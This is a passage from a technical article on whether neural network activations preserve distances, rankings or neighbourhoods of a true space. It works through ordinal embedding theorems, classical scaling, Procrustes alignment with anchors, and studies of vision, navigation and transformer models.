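This doesn't help much with the errors of a trained network. Its activations for a fixed set of inputs always give the same comparisons, so repeating a comparison doesn't average out a mistake or show how much the two distances differ. For example, the bent copy will get the same five comparisons wrong every time.

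### Why the activations themselves may not be metric

The theorem guarantees that a perfect ranking of enough items gives nearly perfect distances only if the activations have the same number of dimensions as the world. The root copy has a perfect ranking, but it uses an extra dimension for every new town, so its distances remain square roots of the road distances however many towns we add. The midpoint argument fails because an item can be equally far from two others without lying between them. If X and Y are 4 km apart by road, their activations are 2 apart. The activation for their midpoint is √2 from each, but it would be 1 from each if it lay halfway between them.

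A less artificial case is a network that combines each item's position with a component that identifies the item. Suppose these identity components all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another and to the position. Unlike the market stalls in the earlier example, they add the same constant $c$ to every squared distance. This preserves the ranking whatever the size of $c$, but changes the proportions. With positions in kilometres and $c=100$, A–B becomes 10.0 and A–E becomes 15.6, so A–E goes from twelve times A–B to about one and a half times. Jain and colleagues had to recover the same constant. It cancels when one squared distance is subtracted from another, so they used the fact that the true points have few dimensions.

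To use the uniqueness theorem, researchers therefore have to take the ranking from the activations and search for a new layout in $d$ dimensions that reproduces it. If the ranking is exact and the items are dense, the new layout will be close to the true one, so the activations contain enough information to draw an accurate map even if their own distances are badly distorted.

The researcher must supply $d$. If $d$ is too small, there may be no layout with the right ranking. If it is too large, distorted layouts such as the root copy become acceptable. The right value is known for cities but usually not for abstract concepts.

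### Distances from a list of neighbours

A nearest-neighbour graph contains much less information than a ranking. For the five towns with *k* = 1, it establishes only that the distances satisfy AB < BC < CD < DE. If A is at 0 km and E is at 12 km, D could be anywhere between 0 and 9 km, whereas the full ranking narrows this to between 6 and 8 km.

Even with many items, it is surprising that such a graph could determine distances, because every item has exactly *k* outgoing links whether its neighbours are 1 km or 100 km away. One item's links therefore don't reveal how long they are. *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs* (Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola, 2014) recovers the missing information from a random walk that repeatedly follows one of the current item's *k* links. The walk drifts towards crowded regions, because more of an item's neighbours lie on its crowded side.

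Let $p$ be the density of items around a point, $\varepsilon$ the distance to the *k*-th neighbour there, and $\pi$ the share of a long walk spent at an item. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that, for large graphs and under certain conditions, $\pi$ is proportional to $p/\varepsilon^2$. The region within $\varepsilon$ of any item also contains about *k* others, so $p$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-d}$. Combining the two gives

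$$\varepsilon\ \propto\ \pi^{-1/(d+2)}.$$

In the plane, an item that the walk visits 16 times as often as another has links half as long. Once we have estimated the length of every link, we can use the total length of the shortest path between any two items as the distance between them.

The formula again requires the right $d$. If the items lie in a plane but we assume ten dimensions, an item visited 16 times as often as another appears to have links 0.79 times as long, when the correct figure is 0.5.

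The proof also requires large neighbourhoods. The number of neighbours must grow faster than

$$n^{2/(d+2)}(\log n)^{d/(d+2)},$$

which in the plane is $\sqrt{n\log n}$. For 39,585 places this expression is about 650, although a condition on growth doesn't guarantee that any particular number is enough. In simulations with up to 20,000 points, Hashimoto and colleagues estimated density almost perfectly with only 50 neighbours. They also tested the method on 2,000 images of handwritten digits. The distances they recovered from the neighbour graph were nearly proportional to the true ones at short range and broadly similar overall.

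The theory behind these results is less secure than the theory for full rankings. Terada and Luxburg (2014), in *Local Ordinal Embedding*, claimed to prove that local comparisons are enough to reconstruct a layout perfectly in the limit. Arias-Castro objected that their argument relies on an earlier proof by Ulrike von Luxburg and Morteza Alamgir that appears to be incomplete. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid that proof but assume that the share of visits varies smoothly between nearby items, which they conjecture is true in general. Arias-Castro's own local theorem has no such gap, but it requires the comparisons among each item's neighbours as well as the graph. It also requires the neighbourhoods to grow faster than $\sqrt{n\log n}$, whatever the number of dimensions.

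In *Point Localization and Density Estimation from Ordinal kNN Graphs Using Synchronization*, Cucuringu and Woodworth (2015) call it unreasonable to expect exact coordinates from ordinal data in most practical cases. To handle large graphs, they divide the graph into overlapping patches and lay out each one separately. Because a neighbour graph has no units, the size of each layout is arbitrary. They estimate the relative sizes from items that two patches share, then rotate and shift the patches to fit together.

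### Shortcuts along the edge

A simpler approach is to count the links on the shortest path between two items and treat them as equally long. This works well if the graph links all items within a fixed distance $r$ of each other and the items densely fill a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Suppose every point in the region is within $\varepsilon_n$ of an item, with $\varepsilon_n \le r/4$. Arias-Castro, Channarond and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Estimation of Latent Distances Using Graph Distances* that multiplying the number of links by $r$ then never underestimates a distance $D$, and overestimates it by at most $r+4(\varepsilon_n/r)D$.

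Some error is unavoidable, because different layouts can have the same graph. With a cutoff of 1.5 km, towns at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 km along a road are linked only to the towns next to them. Towns at 0, 1.4, 2.7, 3.9 and 5 km are linked in the same way, although the gaps between them shrink. No method could tell from the graph which layout produced it. Arias-Castro and colleagues used a pair of layouts like this to prove a lower limit on the error of any method.

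Nearest-neighbour graphs have another problem at the edge of the region. An item on a straight boundary has neighbours on only one side, so its links must reach farther to include *k* of them. If items are spread evenly over a plane, these links reach √2 times as far as those of an item in the interior. Shortest paths between distant items therefore run along the boundary, and long distances come out too short relative to distances in the interior. Adding more items doesn't remove this bias. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that, for evenly spread random items in a rectangle at least three times as long as it is wide, link counting underestimates every distance of at least two widths by some fixed percentage. They suggest that weighting links by estimated density, as von Luxburg and Alamgir had proposed, might cancel the bias, but they didn't prove it.

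Holes cause the opposite error, because paths have to go around them. In a simulated rectangle with its middle missing, link counting visibly distorted the layout. Fitting the layout to only the short distances largely solved the problem. Mild irregularities in shape matter less. For example, Arias-Castro and colleagues obtained a recognisable layout of 3,000 US cities. In a layout of places around the world, oceans would be much larger holes.

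### Spaces that aren't flat

The uniqueness theorem assumes Euclidean space. If any valid set of distances is allowed, a ranking never determines the distances. An increasing function $\ell$ that is zero only at zero and satisfies $\ell(s+t)\le\ell(s)+\ell(t)$ can be applied to every distance without changing the ranking. The inequality ensures that no detour becomes shorter than the direct route, so the result is another valid set of distances. Two such functions are $\sqrt{t}$ and $\log(1+t)$.

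*Recovering metric from full ordinal information* shows that requiring a midpoint between every two points of the space restores uniqueness. Mathematicians call a complete space with this property geodesic. The square root of road distance fails the requirement even if there is a town at every point of the road. A and E are √12 apart, so a midpoint would have to be √3 from each. No town can meet this condition, because it would have to be 3 km from both ends of a 12-km road.

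If two geodesic spaces have the same ranking of distances, their distances must be proportional. So if activations lie on a curved surface, and distances along it rank pairs of items exactly as distances over the ground do, then in the limit of densely spaced items the distances along the surface are also correct up to scale. The ordinal and metric levels therefore coincide for distances of this kind, without any need to know the number of dimensions or construct a new layout.

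With a finite number of items, however, the guarantee is weak. If the longest distance in the space is 1 and no point is farther than $h$ from an item, the ruler's error is at most

$$\frac{48}{\log 2}\,h\,(1-\log h).$$

Keeping this bound below 2,000 km on the Earth's surface would require about 20 million places, spread so that every point is within about 3 km of one of them. The actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem can't establish that for a data set of ordinary size.

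### Rankings of cosine similarity

Comparing activations by cosine similarity in effect places them all on a sphere. The earlier theorems for Euclidean space don't cover this case because they need points that fill a full-dimensional region, and the surface of a sphere has no thickness. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, proved a version for spheres. It starts from a ranking, for every item, of the others by cosine similarity to it. As the items fill an open patch of the sphere, any layout that keeps these rankings on a sphere of the same dimension approaches a rotation or reflection of the original, unless it collapses to a single point.

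On a sphere, unlike in flat space, the rankings also determine the scale. Six equilateral triangles fit around a point on a flat surface, whatever their size, but on a sphere the number depends on how large they are. Five fit if their sides span about 63 degrees, and four if they span 90 degrees. Checking which distances are equal can therefore show how large a patch is relative to the whole sphere. For a patch the size of a country the effect is slight, since a triangle with sides of 1,000 km on the Earth has angles of 60.2 degrees instead of 60. Detecting it would take very dense data and an almost perfect ranking.

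A circle is the exception, because an arc can shrink without changing any comparison. If items fill exactly half a circle, halving all their angles preserves every ranking but fits them into a quarter of the circle. Coda and Arias-Castro therefore require the items to fill more than half the circle. The ring of musical notes would meet this condition if it contained ever finer divisions of pitch, but the days from January to June on a yearly circle would not.

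The restriction on dimensions applies here too. Suppose a network stores each place as a point on a globe and adds an identity component of equal length for each place. The cosine similarities between different places all shrink by the same factor, so their ranking still matches that of the distances on Earth. A search for points on an ordinary sphere would recover the correct layout, even though the angles between the activations are still wrong.

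## Can a few known positions turn relations into coordinates?

Even a perfect table of distances leaves a layout free to shift, turn, flip and change size. To remove this freedom, we need anchors, which are items whose true positions we already know. For example, in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015) computed a layout of five cities from the travel times in a Swiss railway timetable, then rotated and scaled it to match the real map. The fit was remarkably good, although trains run at different speeds and railway lines aren't straight.

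### Classical scaling

Suppose a network represents four places in a plane, F, G, H and U. The squared distances between their activations are 52 for F–G, 34 for F–H, 50 for F–U, 10 for G–H, 58 for G–U and 20 for H–U. Classical scaling, which Warren Torgerson introduced in 1952, turns these numbers into a layout.

1. Put the squared distances in a table with zeros on the diagonal.
2. Double-centre the table. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½.
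3. Find the eigenvectors of the new table, which are lists of numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue.
4. For a layout in *d* dimensions, keep the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Give each a length equal to the square root of its eigenvalue, and read off one coordinate per item from each.

The row means are 34, 30, 16 and 32, and the overall mean is 28. The entry for F and G becomes −½(52 − 34 − 30 + 28) = −8. The full result follows.

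| | F | G | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | −8 | −6 | −6 |
| G | −8 | 16 | 4 | −12 |
| H | −6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| U | −6 | −12 | 0 | 18 |

These are the inner products of the positions, measured from the centre of the layout. A squared distance is the sum of two squared lengths minus twice an inner product, and double-centring removes the lengths. The eigenvalues are 30, 26, 0 and 0, so two dimensions reproduce every distance exactly. The layout is F (2, 4), G (−4, 0), H (−1, −1) and U (3, −3). Reversing the sign of either coordinate for all four points gives an equally correct layout.

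### Procrustes alignment

Suppose we know the positions of three of the places, in kilometres east and north of G. F is at (34, 12), G at (0, 0) and H at (5, 15). Procrustes alignment finds the similarity transformation that brings the layout closest to these anchors in squared error.

We first subtract the anchors' average position, which is (−1, 1) in the layout and (13, 9) on the map. Let $(x,y)$ be an anchor's centred position in the layout and $(u,v)$ its centred position on the map. A plain rotation and a rotation with a flip each have a score, summed over the anchors:

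$$\sqrt{\Bigl(\sum (xu+yv)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum (xv-yu)\Bigr)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\Bigl(\sum (xu-yv)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum (xv+yu)\Bigr)^2}.$$

The plain rotation scores 121.7 and the flip scores 160, so the layout is a mirror image of the map. The two sums for the flip, 96 and 128, are in the ratio 3 to 4, which gives the angle. Dividing 160 by the anchors' total squared length in the layout, 32, gives the scale, 5 km per unit. Together, the flip, rotation and scaling send $(x,y)$ to $(3x+4y,\;4x-3y)$.

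The fit did not use U. It maps U's centred position, (4, −4), to (−4, 28), and adding the map average puts U at (9, 37). A similar method for more than two dimensions uses the singular value decomposition of a matrix. Dokmanić and colleagues credit this method to Peter Schönemann's doctoral thesis.

### Why *d* + 1 anchors are enough

At 5 km per unit, the squared distances from U are 1,250 to F, 1,450 to G and 500 to H. Each distance puts U on a circle around an anchor. Subtracting one circle's equation from another's cancels the squares of U's coordinates and leaves the equation of a straight line. With U at $(x,y)$, the circles around F and G give $34x+12y=750$, and those around H and G give $x+3y=120$. The lines cross only at (9, 37).

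In *d* dimensions, *d* + 1 anchors give *d* such equations, which have a single solution if the anchors are in general position. In the plane, this means that the anchors don't all lie on one line. Finding a point from its distances to known points is called trilateration. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier, 2018) points out that fewer than *d* + 1 anchors can't span the space.

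If we knew only the positions of F and G, we could work out the scale and the first line. U's distance from G would leave two possible positions for U on that line, (9, 37) and about (30, −23), which are mirror images across the line through F and G. With one anchor, the layout could rotate around it and change size, and with no anchors it could also be anywhere.

A similarity transformation of the plane has four continuous parameters (two for the shift, one for the angle and one for the scale), plus a choice of handedness. Two anchors supply four coordinates, enough to determine the continuous parameters. A third anchor determines the handedness, and its two extra coordinates also provide a small test of whether the layout fits the map. On a line, two anchors determine the whole transformation but provide no such test.

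Without anchors, we might try to match the layout to an unlabelled map. An irregular set of places, such as the capitals of Europe, would fit in only one way. A square grid would fit in eight ways, because it looks the same after every quarter turn and in a mirror. In a 4 × 4 grid, knowing the cell of one item is enough to choose among the eight, unless that item is on a diagonal, which leaves two possibilities. Classical scaling may also produce a tilted grid. A square grid is equally spread out in both directions, so its two leading eigenvalues are equal and any rotation is a valid answer.

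### Placing E from rankings alone

Anchors also help when only the ranking of distances is reliable. Suppose we know that towns A to D are at 0, 1, 3 and 7 km, and we want to place E using the root copy. In that copy, the D–E distance ranks between C–D and B–D, which are 4 and 6 km by road, so E is either between 11 and 13 km or between 1 and 3 km. C–E ranks above A–D, which is 7 km, so E must be in the first range. Its true position is 12 km. The minimum-norm probe, given the same four towns, put it at 7 km.

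The same reasoning reveals the distortion in the bent copy, which the probe did not detect. There, D–E is longer than A–D, so E would have to be more than 7 km from D, either beyond 14 km or on the far side of A. Beyond 14 km, E would be farther from B than from C. On the far side of A, it would be farther from D than from A. The bent copy reverses both comparisons, so no position on the road fits.

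In the plane, comparing the unknown item's distance from an anchor with known distances places the item inside a circle around that anchor, outside one, or in a ring between two. From the ranking alone, U is between 15.8 and 29.2 km from H, between 29.2 and 36.1 km from F, and more than 36.1 km from G. These regions overlap in a single patch about 16 km long, which contains the true position. Extra anchors narrow the rings quickly, because the number of known distances between anchors rises from three with three anchors to 45 with ten.

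With many items, researchers usually have a program search for a layout with low Kruskal's stress, then align it to the reference positions by Procrustes. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) does this with models' similarity ratings of rocks, using layouts of 2 to 12 dimensions and reference positions from human judgements. When the items are dense and the number of dimensions is right, the uniqueness theorems imply that the distances in such a layout are also nearly correct.

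### Four parameters or 8,194

A linear probe has much more freedom than a similarity transformation. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), which studies spatial planning on 4 × 4 grids, uses a probe with 2 × *d* weights plus two constants, where *d* is the length of the activation. For 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smallest Llama-2 model, the probe has 8,194 parameters. It can fit 4,097 places in general position to any coordinates, which a similarity transformation can't do even for three places.

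The extra freedom is sometimes useful. In the earlier example of towns and market stalls, it would let a probe ignore the stalls. Classical scaling in one dimension mostly recovers the number of stalls, because they account for most of the distance between activations. With A and E as anchors, it puts B at 29.5 km instead of 1 km. Anchoring a layout therefore tests whether position dominates the relational geometry, while a probe only checks for some direction that encodes position.

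"Procrustes" also covers several methods that differ in how much rescaling they allow. Dokmanić and colleagues allow none, because their distances already have physical units. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) includes one common scale factor, as in the example above. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* scales each dimension separately, which can change which items are nearest to each other, so a good fit of that kind doesn't show that the representation preserves distances or even their ranking.

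### Anchors that are too close together

If the distances contain errors, the choice of anchors affects how far off the other points land. Suppose the anchors are A and B, 1 km apart, and the layout puts B at 1.1 km. The fit then shrinks everything by a factor of 1.1, and E lands 1.1 km short of its true position. With A and D as anchors and the same 0.1 km error in D, E lands only 0.17 km short.

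Arias-Castro and colleagues measure the anchors' spread by their half-width ω, the standard deviation in the direction in which they are least spread out. In their bound, the error in placing new items is proportional to the typical error in the squared distances divided by ω. An error in the anchors' positions can matter more, because the bound multiplies it by up to 1/ω². Anchors along a coast may span hundreds of kilometres but still give poor positions inland, because their ω is small.

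One remedy is to pick each new anchor as far as possible from those already chosen. Choosing anchors at random also works if there are enough of them. A formula from Arias-Castro and colleagues implies that about 170 anchors drawn at random from a uniformly filled disc have at least a 95 per cent chance of having a half-width at least half the disc's. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer anchors may be enough.

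Anchors can also reduce computation. For the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, classical scaling needs all 783 million pairwise distances, while trilateration from 100 anchors needs about 4 million.

### Curved layouts

More anchors can't correct a layout that has the wrong shape. Suppose towns fill a 100-km road and a network represents them like the root copy, with distances equal to the square roots of the true ones. As the towns become denser, the leading coordinate from classical scaling approaches half a cosine wave. If we anchor both ends, a town at $t$ km appears at

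$$50\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi t}{100}\right).$$

The town at 50 km is in the right place, but the one at 10 km appears at 2.4 km. A similarity transformation can't remove the cosine's nonlinearity, so extra anchors only redistribute the error. A layout based on the ranking would avoid the problem.

Language statistics may produce distances of this kind. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) models how often the names of two US states occur together as $10\,e^{-d/20}$, where $d$ is their distance in degrees. If these values are the inner products of the states' embeddings, the squared distance between two embeddings is $20(1-e^{-d/20})$. This increases with $d$, so the embeddings preserve the ranking of distances perfectly. For nearby states it is almost equal to $d$, so the distance between embeddings grows approximately as $\sqrt{d}$. *Do Language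 Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that linear maps from older models to geographic coordinates were hard to learn, and suggested that the two spaces have different structures. A curved layout with a perfect ranking could also make these maps hard to learn.

Isomap, a method from 2000, handles curvature by applying classical scaling to distances along the surface, estimated as before from chains of short steps. The steps must be short compared with the radius of curvature, so that they don't cut across bends, but long compared with the gaps between items. Arias-Castro and colleagues tested it on points from a bent sheet. Quadrupling the number of points halved the error in two dimensions, but at the rate the error fell in 15 dimensions, halving it would take several thousand times as many points.

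Isomap requires a surface that can be flattened without stretching, which excludes the globe. Even four items around a ring can't be laid out flat with their distances intact. If they sit one step apart, neighbours are 1 apart and opposite items are 2 apart, and double-centring gives a negative eigenvalue (the four are 2, 2, 0 and −1), which shows that no flat layout has these distances. Classical scaling drops the negative eigenvalue and returns a square in which opposite items are correctly 2 apart but neighbours are 1.41 apart.

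Adding dimensions, the usual response to a poor fit, can make the fit worse. The sum of all the eigenvalues determines the total of the squared distances, so if some are negative, the positive ones alone add up to too much. *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?* (Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and colleagues, 2021) showed that the error first falls and then rises as dimensions are added. Classifiers that used the layouts also became less accurate.

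### Joining local frames

A network might represent each region accurately but have no consistent frame for the whole world. We can then lay out each region separately and join the layouts, as Cucuringu and Woodworth do with their patches. The items two regions share act as anchors, and their positions in one layout replace true coordinates. In the plane, three shared items are enough if they don't lie on one line. With only two, one region could be reflected across the line through them. Once all the regions are joined, three anchors with known coordinates, from any regions, fix the whole map.

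Errors accumulate along a chain of joins. If every join makes the next region 1 per cent too large, the region after ten joins is 10.5 per cent too large. Anchors at both ends of the chain would reveal the error.

In the earlier example, no single linear probe worked because a town's activation was its distance from A in some contexts and its distance from E in others. Local frames also solve this problem. If we use A and E as anchors in each context, the fit leaves one layout unchanged and reverses the other, and both then give exact positions.

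### Controls

A close fit to the anchors is weak evidence when there are few anchors. Suppose someone swaps the labels of G and H on the map. The best similarity transformation still accounts for 89 per cent of the anchors' squared spread, but it puts U at about (13, −18), 55 km from its true position. Researchers should therefore measure the error on items left out of the fit, and compare it with the error after shuffling the anchors' labels. Three anchors have only six possible labellings, so even a perfect result could arise by chance one time in six.

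*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies such controls to alignment between language models. It uses steering vectors, which make a model more likely to produce a given word when added to its activations. For 56 directed pairs of models, a rotation fitted on 6,000 words mapped the steering vectors for 300 other words from one model to the other. At middle depth, the mapped vectors' side effects on the rest of the vocabulary had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. Shuffled controls scored zero or below. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, only slightly higher than the rotation, which suggests that little of the match depends on the extra freedom.

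Another check is to plot the error on new items against the number of anchors. If the layout is a scaled copy of the map, the error should level off after a handful of anchors, because more of them only average out noise. If the error keeps falling over thousands of anchors, the fitted function is probably learning geography from the anchors themselves.

The anchors and the test items should also come from different regions. For example, if a network had only one dimension per country, anchors in Europe and Asia would not help place Peru, however many there were.

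We can also give the known positions to the model itself. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes an experiment that showed language models a few examples linking words to locations in small grid worlds. GPT-3, the largest model tested, generalised to unseen worlds and to rotated ones, but smaller models did not. A model that had only memorised the usual meanings of direction words would fail on the rotated worlds. However, the experiment tests the model's answers and doesn't measure distances among its activations.

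### Relative representations

Anchors can be useful even if nobody knows where they are. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each item by its cosine similarity to a fixed list of anchors $a_1,\dots,a_m$:

$$r(x)=\bigl(\cos(x,a_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(x,a_m)\bigr).$$

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all the activations leaves these numbers unchanged. Two networks with different axes but the same angles therefore give every item the same description. Shifting the activations does change the numbers, so the method assumes that both sets have roughly the same centre.

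Moschella and colleagues tested this on about 20,000 English words in two sets of static word vectors, with 300 random words as anchors. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same word was about 0.01 for the original vectors and 0.86 for the relative representations. The overlap between each word's ten nearest neighbours was much lower, averaging 0.34 or 0.39 depending on the direction of comparison (1 would mean identical neighbours).

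Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that knowing which items correspond breaks the symmetry between arbitrary coordinate systems. But this aligns one network with another, not with the world. Using distances instead of cosines shows the difference. In the scaled copy, E is 24 units from A and 10 from D. These figures would be the same if the road ran north, ran south or were ten times as long. If we learn that A is at 0 km and D at 7 km, the 14 units between them give a scale of 2 units per kilometre, so E must be at 12 km.

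Relative representations are also sensitive to the choice of anchors. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, trained classifiers on product reviews in one language and applied them to reviews in another without retraining. With 300 random anchors and cosine similarity, classifiers from four other languages scored 67 to 69 out of 100 on French reviews. The researchers replaced the anchors with learned averages of many items, and the cosine with an inner product computed after equalising the spread of the activations in every direction. Scores rose to 92, close to the 94 of a classifier trained directly on the French activations.

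However, equalising the spread removes any stretching of one direction relative to another, and that stretching can change both the ranking of distances and the nearest neighbours. Two networks could therefore have identical relative representations under this measure but differ in which items are closest.

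## Which level do trained networks reach when the true space is known?

Researchers who train a network on rooms, cities or grids know every true position, so they could run all the tests described so far. Most report a coordinate probe or a picture instead, even though coordinates can be readable when other content determines which activations are close together, as in TaxiGPT.

### Distances in rooms, before and after fitting

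The vision model RePT has scores for all three levels. Duan, Hou and colleagues (*RePT*, 2026) trained it on 4,492 recordings of indoor scenes. The model receives 12 images of a scene, the location of a point A in one image and the location of another point B in a second image. From these it computes 16 numbers, called a relation token. It then receives a new view of A and uses the token to predict where B appears in another image. Training does not require it to predict depth, camera position or 3D coordinates.

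The token is the difference between two points' activation vectors, so its length is the Euclidean distance between those vectors. Plotting token lengths against real distances therefore gives a Shepard diagram. Duan and colleagues made this comparison in 55 scenes kept out of training, and repeated it after fitting a linear map from the 16 numbers to real displacements in three dimensions.

| Measure | Raw tokens | Map fitted to the same scene | One map applied to unseen scenes |
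|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of lengths | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Spearman correlation of lengths | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Pearson correlation of angles | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ten nearest neighbours shared | 26% | 47% | 36% |
| Average error in position | – | 0.51 m | 0.90 m |

The raw tokens don't preserve the metric. The distances between them grow with real distance at first but level off for points that are far apart. Most of the misfit is scatter around this curve, because levelling off alone wouldn't lower the Spearman correlation, which is only slightly higher than the Pearson correlation. If both sets of distances are roughly bell-shaped, a Spearman correlation of 0.62 means that the tokens put about 72 per cent of pairs of distances in the right order. The raw tokens give a rough ranking of distances, with many errors among close neighbours.

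The fitted map raises the share of correct comparisons to about 85 per cent by the same calculation. But like any linear probe, it can stretch some of the 16 directions and discard others, so the higher scores reflect the positions a decoder can recover, not the distances among the activations. The test relations also came from the same scene as the training relations and could involve the same points. Duan and colleagues ran a stricter test by applying one map to 39 unseen scenes, but they still had to estimate a rotation for each scene to measure the position errors.

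RePT's design contributes to this geometry. Because each token is a difference, the token from A to B plus the token from B to C equals the token from A to C, provided each point keeps the same view. Real displacements add up in the same way. When Duan and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a small network that could combine the points freely, the model located target points slightly more accurately (0.31 against 0.28 on their accuracy score), but the correlation of lengths after fitting a map to each scene fell from 0.86 to 0.33. So a network can get better at a spatial task while its distances become less faithful.

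Duan and colleagues suggest that RePT learns displacements because they stay the same from every viewpoint, while the positions of points in an image change. If so, the geometry should be weaker in scenes where objects move or bend, which they have not yet tested.

### Better neighbourhoods without better positions

A navigation model provides evidence only about neighbourhoods. In *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next image as an agent moved through Minecraft worlds. The networks combined an image encoder with a self-attention model that tracked the sequence of images. Some had a second training target, which came from a separate module that estimates position from the agent's own velocity, a process neuroscientists call path integration.

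The three worlds were difficult in different ways. One had two identical rooms, another had changing light and a moving minecart, and the third had a forest, a cave and a river. For each network, Yu and colleagues computed the local continuity meta-criterion and the harmonic mean of trustworthiness and continuity, which is low if either score is low. The table gives the improvement from adding the self-motion target, averaged over neighbourhood sizes.

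| World | Trustworthiness and continuity | Meta-criterion | Error in decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rooms | +2.9% | +6.9% | −14.1% |
| Changing indoor scene | +9.4% | +32.3% | −5.1% |
| Forest, cave and river | +9.3% | +31.5% | −16.0% |

These relative gains show which network is better but not how good either one is. A gain of 32 per cent could take the meta-criterion from 0.20 to 0.26 or from 0.60 to 0.79. Since neither score can exceed 1, the gains imply that the network without the self-motion target averaged at most about 0.91 and 0.76 in the changing indoor scene. With five neighbours, the self-motion target sometimes lowered the meta-criterion slightly. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of small clusters of places that merely look alike. They don't say which distance they used to find neighbours.

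Neighbourhood scores can also improve while position decoding gets less accurate. In the world with identical rooms, Yu and colleagues tried three ways of imposing the self-motion target. All three improved the neighbourhood scores, but one increased the error of the position decoder, a small nonlinear network, from 0.0497 to 0.0512.

One experiment tested nearest neighbours on a four-legged robot, which had to identify the closest of several landmarks by finding the stored activation most similar to its current one. It succeeded in nine of ten trials with the self-motion target and four of ten without it. In every failure, it mistook the second-closest landmark for the closest. With so few trials, two equally good networks would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time.

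The study therefore supports partial preservation of neighbourhoods. Yu and colleagues tested neither the ranking of all distances nor their proportions.

### The same positions in different shapes

The training task can change the geometry even when the world and the network's design stay the same. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small six-layer transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city had a random number for a name, and the networks never saw its coordinates. Five of the seven tasks asked for the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction and the perimeter of a shape. The other two asked whether a city lay inside a shape and whether two line segments crossed.

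Park used longitude and latitude as ordinary horizontal and vertical coordinates, so the true space here is a flat sheet rather than the globe. On this sheet, a degree of longitude is the same distance in Norway as in Kenya, and cities just either side of the 180-degree line are at opposite ends.

Park trained a separate network on each task and plotted its activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The activations formed thin threads for the distance task, a curved or flat sheet for the angle task, and separate clusters for the compass task. They tended to form arcs for the triangle area task. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates with an $R^2$ close to 1 from every network except the one trained on crossings, which failed to learn its task.

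The plots rule out metric preservation for the distance network. If its activations were a scaled copy of the cities, they would all lie in one plane and the first two principal components would show the map, but the plots show threads. The network learned to output distances accurately, even though the distances between its activations aren't proportional to the distances it outputs. The later steps of a computation can correct for a distorted layout, just as a probe can.

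A network trained on all seven tasks at once showed a recognisable world map in its first two principal components. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because nobody used the true coordinates to choose the directions. But a two-dimensional plot can hide distances in the other 254 dimensions, and Park did not compare distances, rankings or neighbours with the true map, since the similarity scores only compare networks with each other.

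The analysis also leaves out cities whose numbers begin with zero, about a tenth of the total, because their activations form separate clusters. Park suggests that the networks process digits with a leading zero as a name rather than a quantity. If so, the distance between two cities' activations depends partly on how their numbers are written. A neighbourhood test that included these cities would probably give a lower score.

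New cities can also end up outside the layout, even when a network scores well on the original ones. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. A probe fitted to 4,000 other cities then located the new ones fairly well if the extra questions didn't include distances, but its errors were nearly ten times as large if they did. After extra training on distances alone, the network could use the new cities for distance questions but not for the other tasks. When Park included the invented cities in training from the start, the probe located them as well as any other city.

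The shape can also change from one layer to the next. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies transformers trained on random walks over a square grid. Each walk had to reach a given endpoint after exactly 20 moves, and the network had to predict the next move from the first few. In one version the walker returned to its starting point, in another it had two possible endpoints, and in the third there were obstacles.

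The first attention layer gives nearly equal weight to all moves so far. Each move adds a vector for its direction, with left opposite right and up opposite down, so the average of these vectors is a linear function of the average displacement. For a walker at $(x, y)$ after $t$ moves, the activations therefore encode $x/t$ and $y/t$, along with a measure of time close to $\log t$. Across 36 transformers, linear probes recovered these three numbers on held-out states with an $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.99.

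The researchers also predicted the full activation from the three numbers, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.99. The three numbers therefore leave at most 14 per cent of the variance among the averaged activations unexplained, which rules out a case like the market stalls.

Dividing by $t$ in effect gives the network a separate copy of the grid for each time step instead of one fixed map, and the copies shrink as the walk goes on. A walker at (2, 0) has an $x/t$ of 1 after two moves but 0.33 after six. A walker at (6, 0) after six moves also has an $x/t$ of 1, so only the time coordinate distinguishes it from the walker that reached (2, 0) in two moves. Each copy is close to a linear image of the grid and would preserve the metric if its two axes were perpendicular and had the same scale, but the researchers did not compare pairwise distances.

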